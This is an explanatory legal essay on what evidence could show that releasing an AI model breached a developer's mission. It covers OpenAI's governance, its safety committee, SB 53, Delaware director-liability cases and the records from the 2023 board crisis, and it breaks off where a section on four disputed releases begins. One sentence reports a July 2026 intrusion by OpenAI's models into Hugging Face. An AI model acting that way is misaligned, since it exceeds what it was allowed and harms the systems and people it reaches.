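# Evidence that could tie an AI model's release to a breach of the developer's mission

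## What does it mean to say that releasing a model breached the developer's mission?

Some companies that build the most capable AI models have written a public mission into their founding documents. The mission of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most work) benefits all of humanity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Critics often accuse a company of betraying its mission when a release goes badly or when safety staff thought the model was not ready.

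Saying that a release breached the developer's mission is sometimes only rhetoric. It can also be a legal claim, because a mission in a founding document creates duties for particular people, mainly directors. Whether the claim makes sense depends on what kind of organisation the developer is, which text states its mission, who made the deployment decision, and who has the right to go to court. A deployment decision is a decision to release a model, widen access to it, or run it inside the company.

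### How a mission becomes a duty

The founders of a nonprofit corporation file a certificate of incorporation with a state. The certificate sets out a charitable purpose, and the directors must use the organisation's assets for that purpose. Because a nonprofit has no owners to watch the directors, that job falls mainly to the state's attorney general. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

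A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its certificate must name at least one specific public benefit, and its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. This duty is weaker than a charity director's. The statute doesn't specify how much weight the benefit must get, and section 365 protects directors whose decision is informed and disinterested, provided some person of sound judgment would approve it. The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, first ruled on PBC directors' duties on 29 July 2026, in a dispute over the financing of a student-loan company. It dismissed the claims under that protection, as Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues explained in *Delaware Court of Chancery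 Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026).

OpenAI combines both forms. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and in October 2025 turned that subsidiary into a PBC called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's web page *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the Group's shares at closing and Microsoft held roughly 27%, but the Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not oppose the change, on terms known as the restructuring agreements. Under those terms, both entities have the same mission, and the Group's directors may consider only that mission on safety and security matters. On other matters, such as lobbying, the ordinary balancing duty applies. Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers, advocates and former OpenAI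 staff who opposed the reorganisation, criticised the rule's limit to safety and security in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site critical of the company. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. A director who sits on both boards owes loyalty to the mission at the Foundation, but at the Group must weigh the mission against investors' returns, except in safety decisions. A claimant would therefore need to know which role the director was acting in.

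Anthropic is a Delaware PBC with no charity above it, although it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company, to elect a majority of its directors. Because there is no nonprofit parent for an attorney general to supervise, a claim that an Anthropic release breached the mission would mostly have to rest on the balancing duty, and so be brought by shareholders.

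### Which text is the mission?

OpenAI has stated its mission in different words in several places, but only the versions in its two certificates of incorporation are binding. The nonprofit's certificate, as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, gives its purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and rules out private gain. The Group's certificate adopts that mission as its public benefit, consistent with OpenAI's (2025) promise in a letter to California's attorney general that the PBC would operate under the nonprofit's mission.

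Even the binding text has changed. In 2015 the nonprofit's specific purpose was to fund research, development and distribution of AI technology, according to the background section of a federal court's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. A claimant would therefore need the certificate in force on the day of the release.

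The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the company published in 2018, is much more specific. It covers broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation with others. It also contains a "stop-and-assist" commitment that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if the rival comes close to building AGI first. This is far more useful to a claimant than "benefits all of humanity". But the Charter would have to be in the Group's certificate to bind the company legally, and it is not, as Not For Private Gain pointed out. Paragraph 4 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the Group to publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". An attorney general can therefore use the Charter to interpret the mission, and could object if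 OpenAI took it down, but a departure from one of its principles is not automatically a breach of the certificate.

The mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings has attracted more attention than it deserves as a legal text. Nonprofits describe their mission each year on Form 990, a return to the US tax authority. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the form covering 2024 had dropped the word "safely". Gioino wrote that every earlier filing contained the word, but the wordings reproduced in the article include "safely" only for 2022 and 2023; the older ones refer to building or deploying "safe" AI. The 2024 version is the first without any reference to safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, argued that it will make the boards harder to hold accountable. OpenAI replied that the words changed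 "to serve the same goal".

The deletion probably matters less than Ebrahim fears. A tax return reports the nonprofit's purpose but cannot amend its certificate, whose existing purpose clause matches the short wording on the 2024 form. The Delaware Department of Justice, whose head would be a likely plaintiff, also described the mission in October 2025 as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology". A claimant loses a convenient sentence to quote, but the older filings are still useful evidence of how OpenAI understood its purpose when it released its 2022 and 2023 models.

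A developer could also argue that a particular model was not AGI, so its release could not have breached a mission about AGI. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This defence seems weak, since a duty to ensure an outcome should cover steps on the way to it, but no court appears to have ruled on it. More detail in the certificate would have helped. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* urged OpenAI to use the PBC's charter to explain what safe AGI and benefit to humanity mean. Instead, OpenAI has explained its mission in documents it can rewrite at will, such as its June 2026 policy agenda, which set five "core principles" beside the mission (OpenAI, 2026).

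### How a release decision happens, and what it leaves behind

Large developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards are required for which test results. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI starts a release by testing the model against its framework's thresholds. In *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That finding meant stronger safeguards were required.

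The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, the group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, can overrule the decision.

| Step | Records it should leave | Who ordinarily sees them |
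|---|---|---|
| Testing | Raw results, logs, reports on capabilities and safeguards; the system card, a summary that comes out with the model | Staff; the public sees the system card |
| Internal safety review | The Safety Advisory Group's findings and recommendation, any written dissent | Staff and executives |
| Executive decision | Approvals, launch plans, emails and messages | Executives and the teams involved |
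| SSC review | Committee minutes, requests for more data, formal requests for delay | Foundation directors |
| Group board, where it takes part | Minutes and board papers | Group directors and the SSC chair |

Outsiders may now hold some records too. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four organisations assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

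The strongest evidence among these records would come from the people who owe a duty to the mission, so the SSC's formal powers matter. Under paragraph 9 of the California agreement, the SSC belongs to the nonprofit and oversees safety and security processes for both development and deployment. A contract between the nonprofit and the Group must give the SSC "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions in this area. Under paragraph 10, the SSC's chair, currently Kolter, cannot be a Group director but may attend all Group board and committee meetings, and receives everything the Group's directors receive on AI safety and security. Under paragraph 11, the SSC can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where the applicable risk thresholds would permit the release.

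It is unclear how far this reaches in practice. The contract and the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority are not public. OpenAI has also not explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, as Not For Private Gain (2026) complained. Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more information. The account of that testimony does not identify the models or give the reasons for the delays.

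The California agreement also does not require the SSC to record why it allowed a model's release. Not For Private Gain had asked the attorneys general to require a record at the time of each important decision, showing that the committee had considered only the mission. Lawyers advise company boards to keep similar records to protect themselves. After the July 2026 ruling, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) recommended that PBC boards record their consideration of each competing interest in minutes and board materials. Boards that follow this advice will write their minutes with a lawsuit in mind.

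### Unwise releases, broken frameworks and breached missions

Critics of a release often make three accusations at once, and each would need different evidence. One is that the release was unwise, meaning that a more careful developer would have waited. Courts mostly don't intervene over such mistakes if the directors informed themselves and had no personal stake in the decision.

A release breaks the safety framework if the company departs from its own published policy, for example by skipping a test. That may or may not have legal consequences. Under SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, large developers face penalties for failing to follow the frameworks they publish to comply with it. To comply, OpenAI wrote a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which Not For Private Gain describes as a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The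 Frontier Governance Framework largely concerns models released outside the company, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models used internally. A lapse with an internal model could therefore break the Preparedness Framework but perhaps carry no penalty.

A breach of mission concerns the directors' duty to the purpose in the certificate, and it can occur without a breach of the framework, or the other way around. A developer that files a late report on a harmless model has broken its policy but has not breached its mission. If a model passes every threshold but the SSC sees a serious danger that the thresholds do not capture, and its members let the release proceed to protect revenue, the developer has arguably breached its mission while complying with the framework. Paragraph 11 supports this reading, because a power to halt releases that the thresholds allow would be pointless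 if passing the thresholds always satisfied the mission.

### Who can bring the claim

The attorneys general are the most obvious claimants against OpenAI. Their authority over charities reaches the Foundation's directors, including the SSC's members. Not For Private Gain argued that they could in principle step in if the SSC, for commercial reasons, failed to halt a dangerous release. They can also enforce the restructuring agreements, which California would do in the San Francisco Superior Court. Their general power over the Group is more limited because it is not a charity. They also rarely act. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, a spokesman for Delaware's attorney general said that intervention at the level of a corporate charter "does not happen often".

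A charity's own directors can sue too. California's Supreme Court allowed this in 1964, partly because it doubted that attorneys general could police every charity alone.

Shareholders of a PBC can sue to enforce the balancing duty, but section 367 of the Delaware Code requires that they together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. The Foundation's 26% of OpenAI Group was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, so 2% was worth around $10 billion, more than most holders besides the Foundation and Microsoft could muster. OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, after which plaintiffs would need only $2 million of stock. Shareholders tend to profit from releases, so those who sue may not be typical shareholders. Users and other members of the public cannot bring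 this claim, because a PBC's directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit.

Donors can sue over a breach of mission only in narrow circumstances. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and later sued over its turn to profit, which he called a breach of charitable trust. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* that a donor who gives for a specific charitable purpose can sue to enforce it. Musk kept that right even though he gave through an intermediary, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claim without ruling on its merits, Fortune (2026) reported. That case concerned OpenAI's corporate form. A donor challenging a model's release would have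 to show that the gift carried conditions about how OpenAI deploys its technology.

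## What would a claimant have to prove?

Any claimant would have to prove five things: a binding text, an identified decision and who made it, what those people knew at the time, how and why the decision departed from the text, and a consequence that a court can remedy. If any of these is missing, the claim fails. Public criticism of a release usually covers only one or two of them. For example, an email in which a safety researcher calls a model unready proves what the researcher thought, but not that any director saw the warning or why the release went ahead.

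| Link | Records that could prove it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A binding text | The certificate in force on the day of the release; for OpenAI, also the restructuring agreements | The text states an aspiration, or does not cover this kind of decision |
| A decision and its makers | Launch approvals, minutes, resolutions that delegate authority | The accused directors did not make the decision and did not have to |
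| What they knew at the time | Board papers, test reports and warnings, with proof of who received them and when | The warning never reached them, or they reasonably trusted staff who reassured them |
| A departure from the text, and the reason | Minutes, emails and messages about why the release went ahead | They considered the danger and honestly judged that the release served the mission |
| A consequence a court can remedy | Records of losses, penalties or injuries; proof that the model is still running | The harm would have happened anyway |

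Identifying the right decision-maker can be hard. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled on a suit by Disney shareholders over the hiring of Michael Ovitz as the company's president and the severance he received when he was dismissed. The shareholders argued that the board should have voted on his dismissal. The court held that the directors had no duty to vote because the chief executive also had the power to dismiss him. OpenAI's directors could make a similar argument, because the Preparedness Framework leaves release decisions to the chief executive or a delegate. A claimant would then have to show that the SSC or the board took part, or that the directors failed in their duty to supervise.

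### How bad faith defeats the business judgment rule

The biggest obstacle to suing directors is the business judgment rule. Under this rule, the claimant has to rebut the presumption that the directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that their decision was in the company's interest.

Courts judge how the directors made a decision rather than whether it was right. In its 2009 Citigroup opinion, the Delaware Court of Chancery explained that even a decision a judge considers stupid creates no liability if the directors reached it through a rational process or in good faith. One reason is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to exaggerate how predictable it was. If OpenAI's directors read the test results, questioned the safety team and approved a model that went on to cause serious harm, this rule would probably protect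 them.

A claimant can rebut the presumption by showing gross negligence, for example that directors ignored important information that was readily available. But Delaware lets a company's certificate free directors from paying damages for gross negligence, as Citigroup's did. Such a clause cannot protect directors who acted in bad faith, so a claimant who wants damages will usually have to prove bad faith. Section 365 of the Delaware Code gives PBC directors extra protection. If a director has no conflict of interest, failing to balance the competing interests properly does not count as bad faith for the purposes of such a clause, unless the certificate provides otherwise.

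The Delaware Supreme Court explained what bad faith means in the Disney case. Intending to harm the company clearly qualifies, and gross negligence alone does not. Consciously disregarding one's responsibilities falls between the two and also counts as bad faith. The court's examples were a director who acts for some purpose other than the company's best interests, one who intends to break the law, and one who knowingly fails to act despite a duty to act.

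Suppose that SSC members never opened a report showing that a new model could help people make biological weapons. They were negligent, perhaps grossly, if they overlooked it, but they acted in bad faith if they knew they had to review it and chose not to because the launch date was fixed. The claimant therefore has to prove what the directors knew about their own duties as well as about the model. Most of OpenAI's directors would struggle to plead ignorance of their duties, because paragraph 21 of the California Attorney General's agreement requires everyone who sits on both boards to attend annual training on what they owe to each. Attendance records and training slides would be useful evidence.

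### Claims that the directors failed to supervise

If executives released the model without involving the board, the claimant may have no board decision to challenge. An oversight claim, also called a Caremark claim, covers this situation. The name comes from a 1996 case about directors who allegedly should have known that employees were breaking a law on payments for patient referrals.

The modern test comes from *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006), a Delaware Supreme Court opinion in a suit against present and former directors of the bank holding company AmSouth. Employees had violated the Bank Secrecy Act, an anti-money-laundering law. Directors are liable if they completely failed to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. In both cases they must have known that they were not doing their job. An employee's violation is not enough, because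 even directors who supervise in good faith cannot always prevent one, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* (2006) pointed out. Delaware judges often say that this may be the hardest theory in corporate law to win on.

Shareholders also face a procedural problem because the claim belongs to the company, so the board would normally decide whether to bring it. To sue without asking the board first, shareholders must set out specific facts showing that most of its members could not consider the request impartially, for instance because they face a substantial likelihood of personal liability. Shareholders must do this before discovery, the compulsory exchange of documents and testimony in a lawsuit, so any internal records they can get beforehand are very important.

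### Clovis: warnings in the board's own papers

Clovis Oncology had no drugs on the market and one especially promising one in development, a lung cancer treatment nicknamed Roci. The drug's clinical trial used a standard protocol, RECIST. According to the shareholders who sued, RECIST allowed the company to count a tumour as having responded only if a second scan confirmed that it had shrunk. They alleged that management counted unconfirmed responses to keep up with a rival drug, and that the directors could tell this from their own papers.

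Shareholders obtained those papers through two books-and-records demands, which are requests to inspect company records. They received about 3,000 pages. In June 2014 the directors reviewed a response rate of 58%, and management told them the rate would improve as patients had their second and third scans. A later presentation that year labeled Roci's figure "Unconfirmed". In December a report predicted a rate below 60% and possibly below 50%. The directors still signed an annual report in February 2015 that repeated the inflated figures and a share prospectus in July that gave the rate as 60%. In November Clovis announced that the confirmed rate was as low as 28–34%. Its share price fell 70%, reducing its market value by more than $1 billion.

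Vice Chancellor Slights allowed the shareholders' oversight claim to proceed in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2019). The shareholders had not yet proved anything, because at this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true. Even getting this far was rare. According to *Observations on Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019), no other oversight claim had done so since June 2019, when Delaware's Supreme Court revived one against an ice cream maker's directors in *Marchand*.

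The shareholders could not plausibly argue that Clovis had no reporting system, because a board committee was responsible for compliance with drug regulations and the directors reviewed the trial at every meeting. But this reporting also gave the shareholders their evidence that the directors had ignored warnings. A claimant against a large AI developer would probably be in the same position. A company with a safety framework, an internal review group and a board safety committee clearly has a reporting system, so the claimant would have to find a specific warning that reached the directors and show that they did nothing about it.

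The Clovis directors replied that the protocol was less clear than the shareholders claimed, and that regulators accepted unconfirmed interim results for a drug on an accelerated path to approval. They also argued that the distinction was too technical for them to have noticed. Slights did not think these arguments justified dismissing the case. Several directors had long experience in biotechnology, and the board should at least have asked questions about the labels on the slides. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what managers tell them, but the same labels made such reliance look unreasonable. He left the meaning of the protocol to be decided at a later stage.

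The weakest part of the shareholders' case was the claim that the directors' conduct caused their losses. Slights warned that Roci might not have worked, in which case the share price would have fallen whatever the directors did. An AI developer could similarly argue that an attacker who used its model would have done just as well with a competitor's.

### Does a safety framework count as a binding rule?

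Clovis chose its own trial protocol, just as an AI developer writes its own safety framework. But the US Food and Drug Administration would not approve a drug if the company failed to follow the protocol agreed for its trial. Slights stressed that Delaware courts are more willing to hold directors liable when a company breaks a legal obligation than when an ordinary business risk goes wrong. Developers' frameworks, by contrast, were voluntary before SB 53.

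In the Citigroup case, the bank had lost heavily on securities backed by risky mortgages, and its shareholders alleged that the directors had ignored falling house prices, rising foreclosures, bankruptcies among lenders and billions of dollars in losses at other banks. The court rejected the oversight claim because these signs were public, concerned the market in general and did not alert the directors to misconduct inside the bank. At most, they showed that the directors had made bad business decisions. Citigroup also had a risk oversight committee, which met eleven times in 2006 and twelve times in 2007. *In re Citigroup* (2009), by the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, concluded that the court had recognised a duty to oversee business risk but had made it extraordinarily difficult for anyone to win on that basis.

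A claimant who relied on open letters about the dangers of AI, or on accidents at other laboratories, would be in much the same position as Citigroup's shareholders. An internal report that the model had crossed a threshold and that a required safeguard was missing would be much closer to the Clovis slides. But if no law required the safeguard, the directors could still say they had taken a business risk.

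One can reasonably argue that Citigroup should not apply to dangerous AI models. The court wanted directors to be free to take risks because that is how companies earn returns for investors. But much of the risk from a dangerous model falls on people who will never share in those returns, and a company whose mission concerns all of humanity can hardly treat their safety as an ordinary business matter. To accept this argument, a court would have to extend the oversight doctrine, which Delaware judges have been reluctant to do.

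The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives claimants a more conventional argument. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), and California's attorney general enforces the law. Departing from the framework can now break the law, which makes the case look more like Clovis. Directors who knowingly approved the departure would also fit the Disney example of intending to break the law.

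The California Legislature also banned materially false or misleading statements about compliance with a framework, unless the developer makes them in good faith and with reasonable grounds. This ban may be the closest parallel to Clovis. If a developer announced that a model had passed every required test, but a slide in the directors' papers showed that one test was incomplete, a claimant could use the slide as evidence that the announcement was false.

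SB 53 covers only "catastrophic" risks, roughly those where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage through, for example, weapons assistance, autonomous cyberattacks or loss of control. It probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that encourages delusions in individual users. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

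Vague wording will also make a breach harder to prove. The shareholders in Clovis described a fairly simple rule, that a response counted only after a second scan. A framework that requires "sufficient" safeguards leaves much more room for honest disagreement. The claimant's best evidence would be a paper to the directors stating that the framework required a particular safeguard and that the model did not have it.

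### Evidence that the directors considered revenue

With OpenAI, a claimant may be able to prove a breach without relying on the safety framework. Under paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's agreement, directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The agreement describes this rule as a provision of the OpenAI Group's certificate, and the rule also covers decisions by SSC members.

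At most companies, minutes showing that the directors discussed expected revenue before a launch would help the directors' defense, because they suggest an informed decision. They would also help at most PBCs, where directors are supposed to consider shareholders' interests. But if OpenAI Group's directors were deciding a safety issue, the same minutes could show that they had breached the certificate. The claimant would need to prove only that the directors had considered something they were required to ignore, not that the release was dangerous. That would also be evidence of bad faith, since acting for an improper purpose was one of the examples of bad faith given in Disney.

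The most useful records would be board papers that present what a delay would cost investors alongside the safety findings, or messages urging the directors to approve a model before a funding round. A revenue forecast in the same papers would prove much less, because the directors might have used it for a different decision. OpenAI could also argue that revenue serves the mission by paying for research and computing power. Paragraph 8 excludes investors' interests but does not mention money in general, so directors could perhaps consider whether a delay would leave OpenAI unable to fund safety research, but not whether it would lower the share price. Well-advised directors will make sure the minutes record the concern about research funding.

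A bigger problem is that "safety and security issues" has no public definition. OpenAI could argue for a narrow reading that covers the adequacy of safeguards but treats the launch date, price and choice of customers as commercial matters. The Group's board could then discuss revenue and safety at the same meeting and claim to have considered them separately.

The broader reading seems more convincing for a decision to release a model with known dangers. The SSC can halt releases, and it would be odd if halting one for safety reasons counted as a safety decision but allowing it did not.

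If a court found the phrase ambiguous, it would probably look at how OpenAI has used it. The Delaware Supreme Court did this in the Disney case, where the company's certificate and bylaws did not make clear whether the chief executive could act alone in dismissing the president. It relied on testimony that directors understood him to have that power and that the board had never acted on earlier dismissals of officers. A claimant against OpenAI would want to know which releases the SSC has reviewed and what guidance the directors received about the phrase. The two delays that the SSC formally requested suggest that OpenAI has treated at least some release decisions as safety issues.

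It is also unclear whether the rule applies to the person who makes most release decisions. Paragraph 8 covers the Group's board and members of the SSC. Sam Altman is both OpenAI's chief executive and a Group director, and the paragraph does not specify whether he must ignore investors' interests when he approves a model as chief executive.

Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 8, citing incidents such as the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such incidents are weak evidence of a breach. A serious safety failure may mean that directors supervised badly, but a claimant would still need evidence that the directors had considered investors' interests.

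### What changes when an attorney general sues

An attorney general who sues over the nonprofit's charitable purpose would avoid some of these difficulties. The Foundation's directors have no shareholders whose interests they must balance against the mission, and paragraph 5 of the California Attorney General's agreement requires them to act "in support and furtherance of the Mission". An attorney general also does not have to ask the board's permission to sue or show that asking would have been futile.

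An attorney general would also find harm easier to establish. A shareholder suing on the company's behalf must show that the company was harmed, so a release that endangered the public but increased profits might leave nothing to recover. An attorney general acts for the charity's beneficiaries, so harm to the public is part of the case, and a court could order proper supervision of releases instead of damages.

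The Foundation's directors would still have a strong defence if they had informed themselves and honestly believed that a release would benefit humanity. That belief would be easy to justify because the mission is broad and almost any capable model has some beneficial uses. Paragraph 5 also defines the directors' duties of loyalty and care by reference to Delaware law, so a court would probably respect an informed judgment. An attorney general would therefore need much the same evidence of what SSC members knew and why they did not intervene.

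Enforcing the agreement might avoid the need to prove what the directors were thinking. For example, if OpenAI significantly changed the SSC's authority without advance notice, the attorney general could point to the promise in paragraph 11 and the missing notice. A claim under paragraph 8 would be harder to make. OpenAI represented that the Group's certificate contains the mission-only rule, and Not For Private Gain accepts that it does. If the directors then disregarded the rule, OpenAI could argue that they had breached the certificate but not the agreement. The attorney general could answer that OpenAI had agreed to implement the rule, and that implementing it means more than writing it down. A private claimant could not sue under the agreement, because its terms apply only to the parties, but a qualifying shareholder could still rely on the certificate.

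California's attorney general has the simplest case under SB 53, because the penalty does not depend on whether any director knew about the failure. To prove a breach of the mission as well, the attorney general would need evidence about the directors.

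## What records did OpenAI's November 2023 board crisis bring out, and how?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 and took him back within five days. The dispute led to probably the fullest public evidence so far of how the company made its release decisions. Some of it came out within hours, but the most useful parts came out two and a half years later, through a lawsuit about something else. There is fairly strong evidence that Altman misled colleagues, but much weaker evidence that any release breached the mission.

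### The crisis

In autumn 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the president and board chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked for the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were independent. Several directors had left in quick succession, and the board had not replaced them. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but he later testified that it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

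On 16 November the board voted to dismiss Altman and make Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Sutskever told Altman on a video call the next day. The board also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit the company that night, Fortune (2023) reported.

More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors. Murati's name came first, Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* notes that many employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal coincided with a tender offer that would let them sell shares. Even Sutskever signed the letter, later saying that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

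On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. D'Angelo kept his seat, but Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Bret Taylor joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined the board.

### What OpenAI chose to publish

The first record was a short public statement on 17 November, in which the board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities" (Fortune, 2023). The board gave no examples and did not mention any model.

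The directors were almost as reluctant to explain themselves inside the company. At one meeting, executives gave them 30 minutes to explain their reasons or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. The AI blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #12*, concluded from later reporting that the directors stayed quiet largely to protect Murati, who had supplied much of their evidence. Future claimants may face the same problem, since the staff who know most about a release often have the most to lose if they are named.

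The new board ordered a formal investigation, and OpenAI (2023) announced that Taylor and Summers had formed a committee and chosen the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted.

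WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that the November statement accurately gave the board's reasons. The finding about the statement concerns what the directors believed and does not settle whether Altman had misled them. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

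The full report would be very useful to a claimant, because WilmerHale had access to documents and witnesses from both sides. But it would be hard to get, since OpenAI could claim privilege, the right to withhold confidential communications with lawyers.

### What a former director and a reporter disclosed

Toner gave a first account to the press in December 2023. She recalled an OpenAI lawyer warning her that the firing might bring down the company, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately. Fortune (2023) reported that Toner insisted even the company's destruction might "align with the mission".

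Sutskever later confirmed under oath that Toner had made a similar remark to the executives, even more bluntly. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at the time his answer was "definitely" no. This exchange is useful to a claimant because it shows directors discussing what the mission required of them. But their disagreement would make it harder to argue that the mission had one obvious meaning, and they were discussing whether the company should survive, not whether to release a model.

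Toner said more in a podcast interview in May 2024. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her as saying, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." She also said that executives had given the board evidence of Altman lying. A former director can disclose this kind of information quickly and without a court order, but a podcast host does not cross-examine the guest or ask for the documents.

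In March 2025, The Wall Street Journal published a much more detailed account, an extract from its reporter Keach Hagey's forthcoming book about OpenAI. Drawing on insiders' accounts, she described three disputes about the safety review of OpenAI's models. A claimant could not prove much with an article based on such accounts, but a lawyer can use it to work out whom to question and what to ask for. Lawyers on both sides of Elon Musk's lawsuit later showed the article to Sutskever. He confirmed that he had been waiting for the board's composition to change. Hagey had also written that he expected employees to cheer Altman's dismissal, but he said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

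### What Musk's lawsuit added

Musk's lawsuit concerned OpenAI's shift toward profit-making, but a magistrate judge ruled that the events of November 2023 were relevant to it, which opened Altman's dismissal to discovery. On 1 October 2025, Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath about a 52-page memo he wrote for the independent directors in 2023. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He testified that the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him to collect screenshots, and that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati.

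Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman, who he thought would "find a way to make" the board's discussions "disappear". A claimant therefore cannot assume that the company's files still contain every warning the directors received, although this memo survived and became an exhibit.

Sutskever also wrote a memo criticising Brockman, and his lawyers had a copy. Musk's lawyers complained that they had never received it. Sutskever's lawyer replied that Musk's team had known about the memo and never asked for it. Discovery mostly gives claimants what they already know to request. Sutskever's lawyer also told him not to answer several questions, including what his shares were worth.

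When OpenAI's lawyer asked how the board had gone about the dismissal, Sutskever's lawyer also objected that this had little to do with Musk's claims. That objection would be much weaker in a lawsuit about a model's release, where the main issue would be how people decided to release it.

Evidence from discovery does not automatically become public. Musk's lawyer said during the deposition that the other side had designated it highly confidential from the outset. Excerpts from the transcript came out later, and more of the court file became public when exhibits were unsealed in early 2026, before the trial. Field reported that the public documents include one Murati wrote in 2022 about Altman's management style, lack of transparency and chaotic priorities. It is valuable because she wrote it before any court dispute over the dismissal.

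The trial ran from late April to mid-May 2026. Jurors watched recorded testimony from Murati, Toner and McCauley, and heard from Sutskever, Altman and Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team. The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had warned the lawyers not to turn the case into a debate about AI safety. Musk's lawyers used the 2023 dismissal mainly to attack Altman's credibility, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The testimony therefore covers what Altman told people in much more detail than what the models could do. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whose account was right.

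### The four disputed releases

Three of the four disputes concern the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), an internal OpenAI-Microsoft body that reviewed OpenAI's models before release in 2022 and 2023. The fourth concerns the nonprofit's board of directors.

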